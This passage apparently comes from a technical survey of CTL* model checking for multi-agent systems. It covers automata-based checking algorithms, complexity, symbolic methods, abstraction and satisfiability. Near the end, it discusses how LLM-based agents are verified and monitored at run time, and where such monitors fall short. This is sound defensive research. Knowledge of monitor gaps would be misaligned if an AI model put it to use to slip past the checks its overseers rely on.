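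*BDI Logics for BDI Architectures* reports that there is no generally accepted logical account of intention and that few formal approaches deal with how agents revise intentions. It adds that work on these logics and work on programming BDI agents developed separately, with little influence on each other.

### Intentions without abilities

Adding belief and intention operators does not change the meaning of E. Robot 1 may believe EF in1, meaning that it gets in on some path, and so satisfy Rao and Georgeff's condition for intending to get in, even though robot 2 can keep it out.

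Yadav and Sardina object that CTL-based BDI logics are weak on ability and also leave out the agent's plans. Programmers usually give a BDI agent a library of rules of the form "to achieve this, if you believe that, do the following". What the agent can achieve depends on this library, which Rao and Georgeff's models do not contain.

Meyer and colleagues describe KARO, a logic of actions and knowledge that adds abilities by listing, for each state, the actions the agent is able to perform. An agent has the practical possibility of achieving φ by an action if it is able to perform the action, has the opportunity to do so, and φ can result. It "can" achieve φ if it also knows that it has this practical possibility, and it can intend only what it "can" achieve.

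This excludes intentions for which the agent lacks the skill or the knowledge, but it does not fully determine what an agent can do against others. Under the rule that the robots block each other, moving in from s0 may take robot 1 to s1 or leave it at s0. Because in1 can result, robot 1 has the practical possibility of getting in under KARO, although it cannot guarantee getting in. The definition guarantees the result only for actions with a single possible outcome.

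Yadav and Sardina instead start from the strategies of ATL. In their logic, BDI-ATLES, a coalition operator specifies which plan libraries and goals certain agents have, and those agents may use only strategies that result from following their plans rationally. In one example, an agent and an opponent compete for a piece of gold, which the agent has to bring to a depot. The agent's library has plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it, while the opponent may do anything that is physically possible. An engineer can then compare two claims about the same task φ:

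```
⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ φ → ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(with these plans and goals) φ
```

If the formula is false, the agent could carry out the task, but the plans and goals its programmer gave it are not enough. The logic as Yadav and Sardina define it covers only single-action plans, so a plan for a longer task has to be split into several rules.

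## How a CTL* formula is checked against a model

Even in the passage example, infinitely many paths start at s0, so a program cannot evaluate a formula E ψ by trying them one by one. It can still compute the answer, because every path through a finite model keeps returning to the same states and the program can handle one path quantifier at a time.

### Solving the formula from the inside out

The method goes back to Emerson and Lei, who showed in 1985 how to turn any program for checking linear-time formulas into one for CTL*. The program computes the set of states where each state formula is true. For a basic fact, the model's labels give this set. The program takes the complement of a set for "not" and the intersection of two sets for "and".

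The hard case is E ψ, because ψ may contain further formulas that begin with E. The program solves those inner formulas first. For each one, it adds a fresh proposition (a new basic fact) to the labels of exactly the states where the inner formula is true, then replaces the inner formula with that proposition. The resulting formula has no path quantifiers, so it is an ordinary linear-time formula.

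```
Label(φ):      returns the set of states where φ is true
  φ = true         return all states
  φ = p            return the states whose label contains p
  φ = ¬φ₁          return all states except those in Label(φ₁)
  φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂      return the states in both Label(φ₁) and Label(φ₂)
  φ = E ψ          for each outermost subformula E ψ′ inside ψ:
                       T := Label(E ψ′)
                       q := a fresh proposition
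                       add q to the label of every state in T
                       replace E ψ′ in ψ by q
                   return ExistsPath(ψ)
```

The formula A ψ needs no separate case because it abbreviates ¬E¬ψ. The algorithm can replace a subformula E ψ′ with a new atomic proposition that labels the states where E ψ′ holds, because the truth of E ψ′ at any position on a path depends only on the state at that position.

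For CTL formulas, ExistsPath only has to handle EX p, E(p U q) and EG p. The marking procedure for ATL solves all three if it checks whether a state has a transition into the set, instead of whether a coalition has a joint choice that forces the next state into the set. For E(p U q), it starts with the states where q holds and adds only states where p holds. Full CTL* allows any combination of path operators after E, so ExistsPath needs a more general method.

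### Turning a path formula into an automaton

ExistsPath builds a Büchi automaton for ψ, combines it with the model and searches the result for a suitable cycle. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. It accepts a sequence if it can read the sequence while passing through accepting states infinitely often.

Wolper, in *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas*, derives the automaton from an attempt to label a path by hand. Next to each position we write a set of subformulas of ψ that have to be true there. These sets are the automaton's states. We first push negations inwards until they stand only in front of basic facts, so that ¬F p becomes G ¬p, for example. The sets then have to obey these rules:

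| If a set contains | then |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | it also contains ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ | it also contains ψ₁ or ψ₂ |
| X ψ₁ | the next set contains ψ₁ |
| G ψ₁ | it also contains ψ₁, and the next set contains G ψ₁ |
| F ψ₁ | it also contains ψ₁, or the next set contains F ψ₁ |
| ψ₁ U ψ₂ | it also contains ψ₂, or it contains ψ₁ and the next set contains ψ₁ U ψ₂ |

A set can be paired with a state of the model only if it agrees with the state's label. For example, in1 is true in s1 and false in s0, so a set that contains in1 cannot be paired with s0, and a set that contains ¬in1 cannot be paired with s1.

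The rules for F and U allow a path to postpone what they require forever. On the path that stays in s0, for example, the set {F in1} can repeat without breaking any rule, although robot 1 never enters. Wolper prevents this with an acceptance condition. For each formula F ψ₁, the path must pass infinitely often through sets that either contain ψ₁ or do not contain F ψ₁. Likewise, for each formula ψ₁ U ψ₂, it must pass infinitely often through sets that either contain ψ₂ or do not contain ψ₁ U ψ₂. A path satisfies ψ exactly when we can label it with sets that follow the rules and meet these conditions, starting with a set that contains ψ.

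### Searching for a cycle

The program now combines the model and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product pairs a model state with a set that fits it. One pair leads to another if the model has an arrow from the first state to the second and the rules allow the second set to follow the first. A path through the product is therefore a path through the model together with a legal labelling.

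Because there are finitely many pairs, an infinite path must visit some of them infinitely often. Those pairs can all reach one another, so they lie in one strongly connected component, a largest possible group of pairs in which every pair can reach every other. Conversely, if a component contains at least one arrow and a pair from each acceptance set, a path can visit all of these pairs infinitely often. The program therefore looks for such components and returns every model state s for which some pair of s and a set containing ψ can reach one. A single depth-first search finds all the components in time proportional to the size of the product.

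### A formula that succeeds

AG E(GF in1 ∧ GF in2) means that, whatever has happened so far, the robots can still continue so that each gets in infinitely often. The program starts with the inner formula. GF in1 ∧ GF in2 puts the same requirements on every position, so every set contains GF in1, GF in2, F in1 and F in2. The sets differ only in whether they contain in1 and whether they contain in2, and any set may follow any other.

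| Model state | Sets that fit it |
|---|---|
| s0 | the common formulas only |
| s1 | the common formulas only, or with in1 added |
| s2 | the common formulas only, or with in2 added |

The product's five pairs form one component, because s1 and s2 can reach each other through s0. F in1 requires the component to contain a pair whose set includes in1, and F in2 requires one whose set includes in2. A pair with s1 meets the first requirement and a pair with s2 meets the second, so the inner formula is true at all three states.

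The program adds a fresh proposition q to the labels of s0, s1 and s2, then checks the outer formula, AG q, which abbreviates ¬E F ¬q. A path satisfies F ¬q only if it reaches a state without q, and no such state exists. ExistsPath therefore returns the empty set. Its complement contains all three states, so the formula is true at s0.

### A formula that fails

A GF in1 requires robot 1 to get in infinitely often on every path. The program rewrites it as ¬E FG ¬in1 and looks for a path on which robot 1 eventually stays out for good. Two sets are enough for FG ¬in1:

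```
Set                                       Next set may be     Fits
waiting   {FG ¬in1}                       waiting, settled    s0, s1, s2
settled   {FG ¬in1, G ¬in1, ¬in1}         settled             s0, s2
```

Only "settled" is accepting, since "waiting" contains FG ¬in1 without the G ¬in1 that would fulfil it. The product again has five pairs:

```
Pair             Next pair may be
s0, waiting      s0, s1 or s2 with waiting; s0 or s2 with settled
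s1, waiting      s1 or s0 with waiting; s0 with settled
s2, waiting      s2 or s0 with waiting; s2 or s0 with settled
s0, settled      s0 or s2 with settled
s2, settled      s2 or s0 with settled
```

The two "settled" pairs form an accepting component, which every other pair can reach. E FG ¬in1 is therefore true at all three states, and A GF in1 is false at all of them.

The search also yields a counterexample. The shortest cycle in the accepting component leads from the pair of s0 and "settled" back to itself. Dropping the automaton state from each pair leaves the path s0, s0, s0, ..., on which the passage stays empty forever. A program can always report such a path as a finite stretch followed by a loop. For the counterexample that starts at s1, for instance, the stretch is s1 and the loop is s0.

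An engineer who reads this counterexample has to decide whether the robots could really behave like that. If not, a fairness condition can exclude the path. The condition can be written into the formula, but this makes the automaton larger. Emerson and Lei describe a direct method for conditions of the form "p infinitely often, or from some point on always r", which include strong fairness. If p is true nowhere in a component, a path that stays in the component can meet the condition only by eventually keeping to states where r is true, so the program deletes the other states and examines what remains.

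Robot 1 was certain to get in under two assumptions. The first is that if the passage is empty infinitely often, robot 1 is inside infinitely often. The second is that robot 2 is outside infinitely often. The program looks for a fair path on which robot 1 never gets in. It deletes s1, which leaves the component of s0 and s2. Robot 1 is never inside in these states, so by the first assumption the passage cannot be empty infinitely often, and the program deletes s0. It then deletes s2, because robot 2 is never outside there, contrary to the second assumption. No states remain, so robot 1 gets in on every fair path. With only the first assumption, the search would have stopped at s2 and reported the path on which robot 2 enters and stays.

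### Why some counterexamples need branches

A single path is enough to refute a linear-time formula. Rensink (2026), in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, calls this one of the advantages of LTL over CTL, where a single path may not be enough to show that a formula is false.

One example is the warehouse robot that may go in for a single repair, with the states w (working), r (under repair) and f (repaired). AF AG working is false at w, but every path from w satisfies FG working, so no single path refutes the formula. The counterexample is the path that stays at w together with a side branch from w to r, by which the robot could still stop working.

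The branch comes from how the algorithm handles nested formulas. The negation of the formula is EG EF ¬working. The program first finds that EF ¬working is true at w and r and marks both with a fresh proposition q. It then finds the loop at w as evidence for EG q. Showing that q holds at w requires a second path, from w to r. With deeper nesting, the second path may need side branches too.

Clarke, Jha and colleagues (2002), in *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking*, showed that tree-like structures suffice as counterexamples for the part of CTL that uses only the quantifier A, with negation only on basic facts, and for a large class of richer logics. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (2012) gives tree-like counterexamples for formulas about time and knowledge. Its algorithm works down through a true formula, finds a path for each operator and returns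 an annotated tree.

A tree is not always enough when an E formula fails, because its failure concerns all paths. In the model where robot 1 may break down, AG EF in1 is false at s0. The path from s0 to d0, where robot 1 is broken, is the first half of the counterexample. The second half has to show that robot 1 cannot get in from d0, and for that we need every state reachable from d0 and every arrow that leaves those states:

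```
s0 → d0
d0 → d0, d2
d2 → d2, d0
```

Rensink calls d0 and d2 closed in this evidence because the evidence includes all their outgoing arrows. It needs only one arrow from s0, so s0 can remain open. In a large model, the closed part may contain most of the states. Rensink concedes that drawings of such evidence help people only when the model is small.

### Costs when the model lists every state

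Jamroga and Penczek give the following costs, where |M| is the number of states and transitions in the model and |φ| is the length of the formula:

| Logic | Time | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | proportional to \|M\| · \|φ\| | P-complete |
| LTL | proportional to \|M\|, exponential in \|φ\| | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL* | proportional to \|M\|, exponential in \|φ\| | PSPACE-complete |

The automaton's states are sets of subformulas, and n subformulas have 2ⁿ subsets, so the automaton can be exponentially larger than ψ. The product can pair each automaton state with each model state, so its size and the search time are at most |M| times an exponential in the length of ψ.

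Checking a CTL* formula takes no more time than checking an LTL formula of the same length, because the program calls ExistsPath at most once for each path quantifier, on formulas whose combined length does not exceed that of the original. The time for each call grows exponentially with the length of its formula, so several short formulas together take less time than one long one. If a formula of length 20 contains two separate parts of lengths 8 and 10, for example, 2⁸ + 2¹⁰ is only about 0.1 per cent of 2²⁰.

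The program can check a formula in polynomial memory because it does not have to store the product. *Verification*, by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, describes a search that guesses a path through the product one pair at a time. The search stores only the current pair, the accepting pair to which the path must return, and a step counter, which together fit into polynomial memory. By a standard result in complexity theory, the guessing can be eliminated while memory use stays polynomial. LTL model checking is therefore in PSPACE, and so is CTL* model checking, because the sets of states for the inner formulas also need only polynomial memory.

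No method is likely to avoid the exponential time altogether. Suppose we want to know whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers a few alternatives such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". This is a standard NP-complete problem. We can build a model whose paths go through one of two states for each variable in turn, one for "true" and one for "false", and label each state with the clauses that this choice satisfies:

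```
E(F c₁ ∧ F c₂ ∧ ... ∧ F cₘ)
```

This formula is true at the start exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all m clauses, so checking even simple path formulas like this one is NP-hard. Emerson and Lei point out that the problem becomes easy if every F is replaced by GF. A path that visits every clause infinitely often must eventually stay in one strongly connected component, so the program only has to look for a reachable component that contains them all. With F, following one branch may rule out returning to the others.

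The worst case is a poor guide to typical specifications. According to Wolper, engineers almost always write short formulas, and improved constructions keep the automata small by creating only the states needed. He notes that exponential growth is unavoidable for formulas that encode an n-bit counter, but thinks such formulas are very unlikely in practice. Esparza and colleagues attribute the practical difficulty to the factor |M|, because models are typically much bigger than formulas.

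The memory needed to check a formula can grow much more slowly than the model. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) uses automata, a method that people had long thought would take too much computation for branching time. It builds an automaton for the entire formula, which reads whole trees, and combines it with the model in one step. For a formula of length m and a model of size n, CTL* checking then needs memory of the order of m(m + log n)². If the formula stays the same and the model grows from a thousand states to a million, log n only doubles. For a fixed formula, CTL and CTL* are both in NLOGSPACE, so the gap between them in the table comes entirely from the length of the formula.

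### Adding knowledge

Under the observational semantics, Kong and Lomuscio extend the algorithm to CTL*K with one more case for each knowledge operator. To compute Label(Kᵢ φ), the program:

1. finds the reachable states where φ is false
2. adds every reachable state that looks the same to agent i as one of these
3. returns all the other reachable states.

For K₁ ¬in2 in the passage, the first step gives s2. The second adds s0, because robot 1 is outside in both states. The third leaves s1. For common knowledge, the program repeats the second step for all members of the group until the step adds no more states.

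Each case takes polynomial time, and the program marks the resulting states with a new proposition, as it does for E ψ′. To check A GF K₁ ¬in2, it marks s1 with a new proposition k and checks A GF k. Since k is true at the same states as in1, the search finds the same accepting component and reports the same path, which stays in s0. Only ExistsPath still takes exponential time, so CTL*K is in the same complexity class as CTL*.

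This method does not work under perfect recall, because the truth of K₁ empty at s0 then depends on the history, so the program has no fixed set of states to mark. It first has to build a larger model whose states also record robot 1's information set.

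## How checking copes with very large models

Suppose a warehouse has twenty passages, each with its own pair of robots that follow the rules of the passage example. Each passage is in one of three states, and every combination can occur, so the warehouse has 3²⁰ global states, about 3.5 billion. The seven transitions of a single passage combine into 7²⁰ transitions, about 8 × 10¹⁶. Each additional passage would triple the number of states, and engineers call this growth state explosion. Checking a given CTL* formula takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and an ordinary computer could not even store a list of all these transitions.

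### Models described by a program

Engineers don't write out every state of a large system. Forty small tables, one for each robot, describe the warehouse completely, so it makes sense to measure the complexity of checking against the length of that description. Jamroga and Penczek report that, by this measure, CTL checking is PSPACE-complete rather than P-complete when the model is a set of processes that run side by side. A program with r yes-or-no variables can simulate any computation that uses r bits of memory, so even checking EF p can require determining whether such a computation ever reaches a given result.

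CTL thereby loses its theoretical advantage over CTL*. The memory needed to check a fixed CTL* formula grows with the logarithm of the number of states, and that logarithm is at most r here. CTL* checking is therefore also possible in memory polynomial in the length of the description. It is at least as hard as CTL checking because every CTL formula is also a CTL* formula. Checking either logic can still take time exponential in r.

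### Sets of states as decision diagrams

Symbolic model checking avoids the list by computing with whole sets of states. In the warehouse, let aᵢ mean that the first robot of passage i is inside, and bᵢ that the second one is. A set of states is then a Boolean function of forty variables, which is true for the states in the set. A binary decision diagram represents such a function as a series of questions, and it stores identical remainders only once. For the set of states in which no two robots share a passage, the questions about passage 1 are:

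```
a₁?  no   →  go on to passage 2
     yes  →  b₁?  no   →  go on to passage 2
                  yes  →  the state is not in the set
```

The other passages need the same two questions each, so about forty nodes represent 3.5 billion states. But if the questions about a₁ to a₂₀ all come before those about b₁ to b₂₀, the diagram has to keep track of all twenty answers, and it grows to about two million nodes. Jamroga and Penczek use this function to show that the diagram for the same set can be linear or exponential in size, depending on the order of the questions. Model checkers therefore usually try to improve the order while they run.

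The arrows also form a set, described by the variables for the present state and a second copy for the next state. To find all states with an arrow into a set S, the program combines the diagram for the arrows with the one for S and then removes the next-state variables. Removing a variable means accepting a state if at least one value of the variable works. With this operation and those for "and", "or" and "not", the program can run the marking procedures for CTL on diagrams. Similarly, it can compute the states in which an agent knows a fact by removing the variables the agent cannot see.

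In the warehouse, a search from the state with every passage empty finds all 3.5 billion states in one round, because each passage can go from empty to any of its three states in one step. A second round finds nothing new. The search works so well because the passages do not affect each other. When the agents' variables depend on each other in complicated ways, the diagrams can become as unmanageable as the list.

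### Path formulas without a list of automaton states

Full CTL* needs an automaton for each path formula, and the depth-first search for its accepting cycles visits states one at a time, which would forfeit the advantage of diagrams. The symbolic tableau avoids both the list of automaton states and the depth-first search. It adds a few variables to the model, each of which records a promise about the rest of the path. For F in1, one variable y is enough:

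```
y          from the next state on, robot 1 gets in at some point
F in1      is true when   in1 ∨ y
each step  y is true now exactly when in1 ∨ y is true at the next state
fairness   in1 ∨ ¬y is true infinitely often
```

The fairness condition excludes paths on which, from some point on, y stays true but in1 never holds. E F in1 is then true at a state exactly when some value of y makes in1 ∨ y true there and a fair path starts from the state with that value. A CTL checker can test whether a fair path exists by checking EG true with E ranging only over fair paths. We can also use y to check whether robot 1 can stay out forever. It can at s0 and s2, where a fair path starts with in1 and y both false.

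To find the states where fair paths start, the program begins with every combination of a model state and values for the new variables. It repeatedly deletes any combination that, for at least one fairness condition, cannot reach a state satisfying that condition in one or more steps within the remaining set. The program does all of this with operations on sets.

Kong and Lomuscio built this method into MCMAS to make a checker for CTL*K. A formula with several path quantifiers needs several tableaux, and an older approach would have written a new input file and rebuilt the model for each one. Their checker keeps one model in memory throughout, so later steps can reuse earlier diagrams and variable orders.

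### Fifty cryptographers at dinner

A 2017 test of the result used a standard puzzle about anonymity. Some cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Everyone announces whether the two coins they see are the same or different, but the person who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the cryptographers paid.

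One experiment compared MCMAS's original algorithm for CTL with knowledge with the new, more general one. Both checked the requirement that nobody ever knows that a particular other person paid. With 25 cryptographers, the original took 0.8 seconds and the new one 3.0. Both first had to find the reachable states, which took 38 seconds, so the total rose by only about six per cent. From 30 cryptographers on, the original crashed because of the length of the formula, while the new one still worked with 50.

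A second experiment compared the new checker with MCK, another checker for CTL*K. The requirement was that a cryptographer who has not paid eventually knows either that nobody at the table paid or that somebody else did, without knowing who. A third experiment repeated the dinner endlessly and let the person who paid break the rules when announcing. Times are in seconds:

| Cryptographers | One dinner: new checker | One dinner: MCK | Repeated: new checker | Repeated: MCK |
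|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 4.2 | 0.12 | 172 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 143 | 0.21 | over 6 hours |
| 5 | 0.11 | 241 | 0.37 | crashed |
| 6 | 0.20 | crashed | 0.61 | crashed |
| 50 | 552 | crashed | 1,043 | crashed |

With 50 cryptographers, the puzzle has about 1.94 × 10³² reachable states for a single dinner and about 3.25 × 10⁶² for repeated dinners. With 60, the new checker also exceeded the six-hour limit on the repeated version. Kong and Lomuscio could not say for certain why MCK was slower. They tested only this puzzle, whose participants all follow nearly the same rules, and such regularity favours small diagrams. The times are therefore a poor guide to performance on systems with many different agents.

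The requirement for the repeated dinner shows what the extra expressive power is for. Let "none" mean that nobody else knows that cryptographer 0 paid, and "obey" that she announces what the rules require:

```
paid₀ → AG(none → E(GF obey ∧ GF ¬obey ∧ G none))
```

If nobody has found her out yet, she can keep sometimes obeying and sometimes breaking the rules forever without being found out. The formula is true partly because the cryptographers in this model forget earlier announcements. It also depends on their not sharing information. Her two neighbours together see both of her coins, so her first false announcement gives them distributed knowledge that she paid.

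### Tools

Few programs check full CTL* for agents. Most support one of its fragments, sometimes with additions:

| Tool | Formulas |
|---|---|
| MCMAS | CTL and ATL, with knowledge |
| MCMAS as extended in 2017 | CTL*K |
| MCK | CTL*K, with several assumptions about memory |
| VerICS | part of CTL*K, with E as the only path quantifier |
| NuSMV and its successor nuXmv | CTL and LTL, without knowledge |
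| UPPAAL | simple branching-time formulas, with clocks |
| ATL*AS (2025) | ATL*, which contains CTL* |

VerICS uses bounded model checking, which considers only paths up to some length k, including those that loop back to an earlier state and so represent infinite paths. It builds a Boolean formula that is satisfiable if one of these paths satisfies the formula being checked, and passes it to a satisfiability solver. Jamroga and Penczek report that such solvers can often handle hundreds of thousands of variables. The method can confirm an E formula or refute an A formula, since one witness or one counterexample is enough. If it finds none up to length k, a longer one might still exist.

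### Merging states

An engineer can also make the model smaller. A may-abstraction merges states into groups and draws an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. Every path of the original model then has a counterpart in the smaller one, which may also have extra paths. If the members of each group agree on the facts that a requirement mentions, and the requirement holds in the smaller model, it also holds in the original. This is true of every requirement written in ACTL*, the part of CTL* in which A ("on all paths") is the only path quantifier and negation applies only to basic facts.

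It does not hold for formulas with E. In the model where robot 1 may break down outside the passage, we can merge each broken state with the working state that has the same label. This gives the passage example, where AG EF in1 is true. The formula is false in the original model, because a broken robot never gets in. The merged states have paths into the passage that only a working robot can take.

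An A formula can also fail in a may-abstraction even though it holds in the original model. For example, merging the two empty states of the turn-taking lock lets robot 1 enter twice in a row. A counterexample from the abstraction may be spurious, so the engineer has to check whether the original model can produce it. A must-abstraction instead keeps only steps that the original can certainly take. Its counterexamples are always real, but an A formula that holds in it may still fail in the original.

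Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, merge states by deleting variables from the descriptions of the agents. Their program first estimates which values a variable could have at each point of an agent's behaviour, and may include some it never has there. It then replaces every step that uses the variable with one copy of the step for each of these values. This avoids building the full model, which is often where checking fails.

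Their test case was a simplified postal election. Voters ask for a voting package, fill in a declaration and a ballot, and send them back, though they may forget to sign or to vote. The requirement was that the election authority never counts more votes than it sent packages, and never sends more packages than there are voters. The last two columns give the results after Jamroga and Kim deleted what voters remember about their signature and vote, and, at some points, the record of their declarations:

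| Voters, candidates | Original: states | Seconds | Reduced: states | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 5.2 million | 25 | 42,000 | 0.4 |
| 6, 2 | 34 million | 170 | 207,000 | 1.8 |
| 6, 3 | out of memory | – | 297,000 | 4.7 |
| 8, 3 | out of memory | – | 14 million | 349 |

The requirement was true in every reduced model that fitted into memory, so it is true in the corresponding originals. A reduction by a factor of over a hundred allowed only three more voters, because each additional voter multiplies the number of states. Must-abstraction saved no noticeable time on a false requirement, because UPPAAL stops at the first counterexample and found one almost at once even in the full model.

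Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the method to agents with clocks. If the small model also matches every delay of the original, the result for A formulas carries over to formulas with time limits. They modelled voting in Estonia, where postal, internet and paper votes have different time windows, and added a coercer who punishes voters who disobey. One requirement was that a voter whom the coercer orders not to vote can avoid punishment only by not voting.

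With four voters and three candidates, the full model had 79 million states and took 369 seconds and about 7 gigabytes of memory. The best reduction left 400,000 states and took 5 seconds and 45 megabytes. Reduction raised the largest number of voters the checker could handle from three or four to six or seven. Deleting each voter's chosen way of voting sharply reduced the number of states, but deleting the authority's tally and its count of participants did not reduce it at all. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to automate the choice of variables and recommend asking someone who knows the system.

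### From the model to the real system

These theorems compare one model with another, but no checker can determine whether the original model matches the real election. Jamroga and Kim warn that in realistic cases people may not know whether they are verifying what they think they are, especially if the system includes human behaviour. In the Estonian model, for example, the coercer decides by applying a fixed rule to the evidence a voter shows, so the result does not cover a coercer who bluffs or learns of the vote in some other way.

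The logic of abstraction still shows how the model must match the real system. For a result about all paths, the model must allow everything the real system can do, and may allow more. For a result that some path exists, the real system must be able to do what the model does on that path. A formula such as AG EF in1 needs both. An engineer who is unsure how a robot behaves can therefore give it extra choices in the model and still trust a positive result for an A formula, but the extra choices can make an E formula true in the model when it is false of the real system.

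### Agents built on language models

Agents whose decisions come from a large language model, a program trained to continue text, are an extreme case of this uncertainty. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes such an agent as a language model, a tool runner that calls other programs, and a runtime that passes text between the two. The runtime adds the output of each call to the text that the model reads next, so the agent's state includes a growing text. As a result, nobody can list all the agent's states or say reliably which outputs can never occur.

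The verification tool AgentVerify replaces the language model with an oracle that may return any answer, so the surrounding software becomes a finite-state machine that a model checker can handle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the tool as using CTL, while *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes it as using LTL. In either case the oracle works like a may-abstraction. If a formula that uses only the path quantifier A is true of the machine, it holds whatever the language model writes, provided that the machine describes the surrounding software correctly. If EF p is true of the machine, the path to p may depend on an answer that the language model never gives.

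*CaMeLoT* (2026) checks a plan before the agent carries it out. A language model writes the plan as a Python program, and the system translates the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program. The checker nuXmv then tests the machine against CTL formulas. If a formula is false, nuXmv returns a path that violates it, and the system tries to repair the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The formulas in the examples do not need branching time.

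*SENTINEL* (2025) applies CTL to agents that act in simulated physical environments. It runs an agent several times from the same starting state and merges the runs into a tree, so the checker evaluates shared beginnings only once. With 500 rules, a check took about 1.07 seconds on average. The tree contains only the sampled runs, so the quantifier A here means "on all sampled runs". A violation in the tree is real, but a rule that holds there may still fail in another run.

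### Checking rules at run time

Other systems check the agent while it works. *LogicGuard* (2025) translates LTL rules into an automaton and uses it to test each action proposed by an agent in Minecraft. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks sequences of tool calls against rules for finite runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies such checks offline on two benchmarks, using a temporal logic that can also refer to data and time limits.

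Many run-time rules, such as "the agent sends no payment unless the user has approved it", depend only on what has already happened, so a monitor can always decide them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes run-time checks as a complement to full verification where full verification is impractical. It also notes that simple backward-looking logic cannot limit the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it cannot count.

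Observed runs and the oracle model support different conclusions:

| Formula | Runs observed so far | Model with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | one run can refute it, none can confirm it | if true in the model, true of the agent |
| AF p | a finished run without p refutes it, none can confirm it | if true in the model, true of the agent |
| EF p | one run can confirm it, none can refute it | if false in the model, false of the agent |
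| AG EF p | runs can neither confirm nor refute it | neither result carries over |

A monitor that can block actions can guarantee more than one that only observes. Suppose language models drive the two robots, and a lock on the passage refuses entry whenever the other robot is inside. Then AG ¬(in1 ∧ in2) is true whatever the language models output, as long as no robot can bypass the lock. But blocking cannot make a robot ask to enter, so it cannot guarantee AF in1. A lock that never opens also satisfies the safety requirement, but it makes EF in1 false.

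A monitor also enforces only what its rules cover. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, check messages between negotiating agents against the rules of the negotiation before passing them on, and deliberately do not try to prove anything about all possible states. They ran 30 auctions per language model under rules that make an honest bid the best choice. One model bid its true valuation every time, and another did so in only 3.3 per cent of cases. Both followed the same rules, so neither the auction's design nor checking the form of messages determines how an agent will bid.

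*Toward Safe LLM Agents* remarks that safety is a matter of probability for agents whose behaviour depends on chance. The CTL* quantifiers E ("on some path") and A ("on all paths") ignore probability. If a language model writes a harmful command once in a billion runs, it does so on some path but not on all paths, and the same would be true if it did so every second run. Sampling runs can give an engineer a statistical answer, which no CTL* formula can express. If 300 independent runs under the same conditions contain no violation, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one run in a hundred would contain one.

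## Whether a specification can be met at all

A model checker can tell an engineer that one design violates a specification, but not whether any other design would satisfy it. If two requirements contradict each other, every revision of the design will fail. *Satisfiability* is the question whether a specification is consistent, so that, as *Cycle Detection in Computation Tree Logic* (2016) puts it, a corresponding system is feasible. *Synthesis* goes further and asks for a program that meets the specification whatever its environment does. Vardi and Wilke treat model checking, satisfiability and synthesis in one framework by translating formulas into automata. For AF in1, "robot 1 is certain to get in", the three questions have different answers:

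| Question | In the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking: does this model satisfy the formula? | Is AF in1 true at s0 of the passage example? | No, because both robots may wait forever. |
| Satisfiability: does any model satisfy it? | Is AF in1 true at some state of some model? | Yes, for example if robot 1 is always inside. |
| Synthesis: can we build the agent so that it holds whatever the others do? | Can we program robot 1 so that it gets in from s0 whatever robot 2 does? | No if the robots block each other, yes if robot 1 has right of way. |

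### Two requirements that exclude each other

Suppose one engineer wants robot 1 to clear the passage quickly, and another wants it never to have to wait:

```
AG(in1 → AX ¬in1)    after entering, robot 1 must be out at the next step
AG EX in1            robot 1 can always be in at the next step
```

Each requirement is satisfiable on its own. AG(in1 → AX ¬in1) is true in the original passage with a lock, where a robot always crosses in one step. AG EX in1 is true in a model with a single state, labelled in1, that leads back to itself. To see that no model satisfies both, suppose that both are true at some state s:

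1. Because AG EX in1 is true at s, some next state t has robot 1 inside.
2. The state t lies on a path from s, so EX in1 and in1 → AX ¬in1 are both true at t.
3. Robot 1 is inside at t, so AX ¬in1 is true there, and robot 1 is outside at every state that can follow t.
4. But EX in1 is also true at t, so robot 1 is inside at some state that can follow t. This is a contradiction.

The argument doesn't depend on any details of the passage, so it also holds for models with infinitely many states. The second engineer probably meant AG EF in1, "robot 1 can always still get in". The passage with a lock satisfies both this formula and AG(in1 → AX ¬in1).

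A satisfiability checker can also test whether one requirement implies another, which is true exactly when no model satisfies both the first and the negation of the second.

### Small models for CTL

Emerson and Halpern (1985) proved in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* that if a CTL formula of length n is true in some model, it is true in one with at most n · 8ⁿ states. Because of this small-model property, a program can determine whether a CTL formula can be met without trying every possible model, which would be impossible.

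Merging states that agree on all parts of the formula shrinks a model, but it can make AF formulas false. Suppose robot 1 waits outside for a fixed number of steps before it goes in, and the model has one state for each possible number of steps left. AF in1 is true at every state. The parts of a formula can be true or false in only finitely many combinations. Since there are infinitely many waiting states, at least two of them merge. The merged model then contains a loop on which robot 1 waits forever, so AF in1 is false there.

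Emerson and Halpern showed that the merged model still contains enough information to build a genuine model within the size bound. For every state where AF in1 was true, the merged model includes a finite, loop-free piece in which robot 1 gets in on every branch. They built the genuine model by copying these pieces and joining the copies.

For a formula of length 10, the bound is already about 10.7 billion states, so their algorithm does not search through models one by one. It starts with all candidate states and deletes those that cannot occur in any model:

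1. List every set of parts of the formula (and their negations) that could be exactly the true ones at some state.
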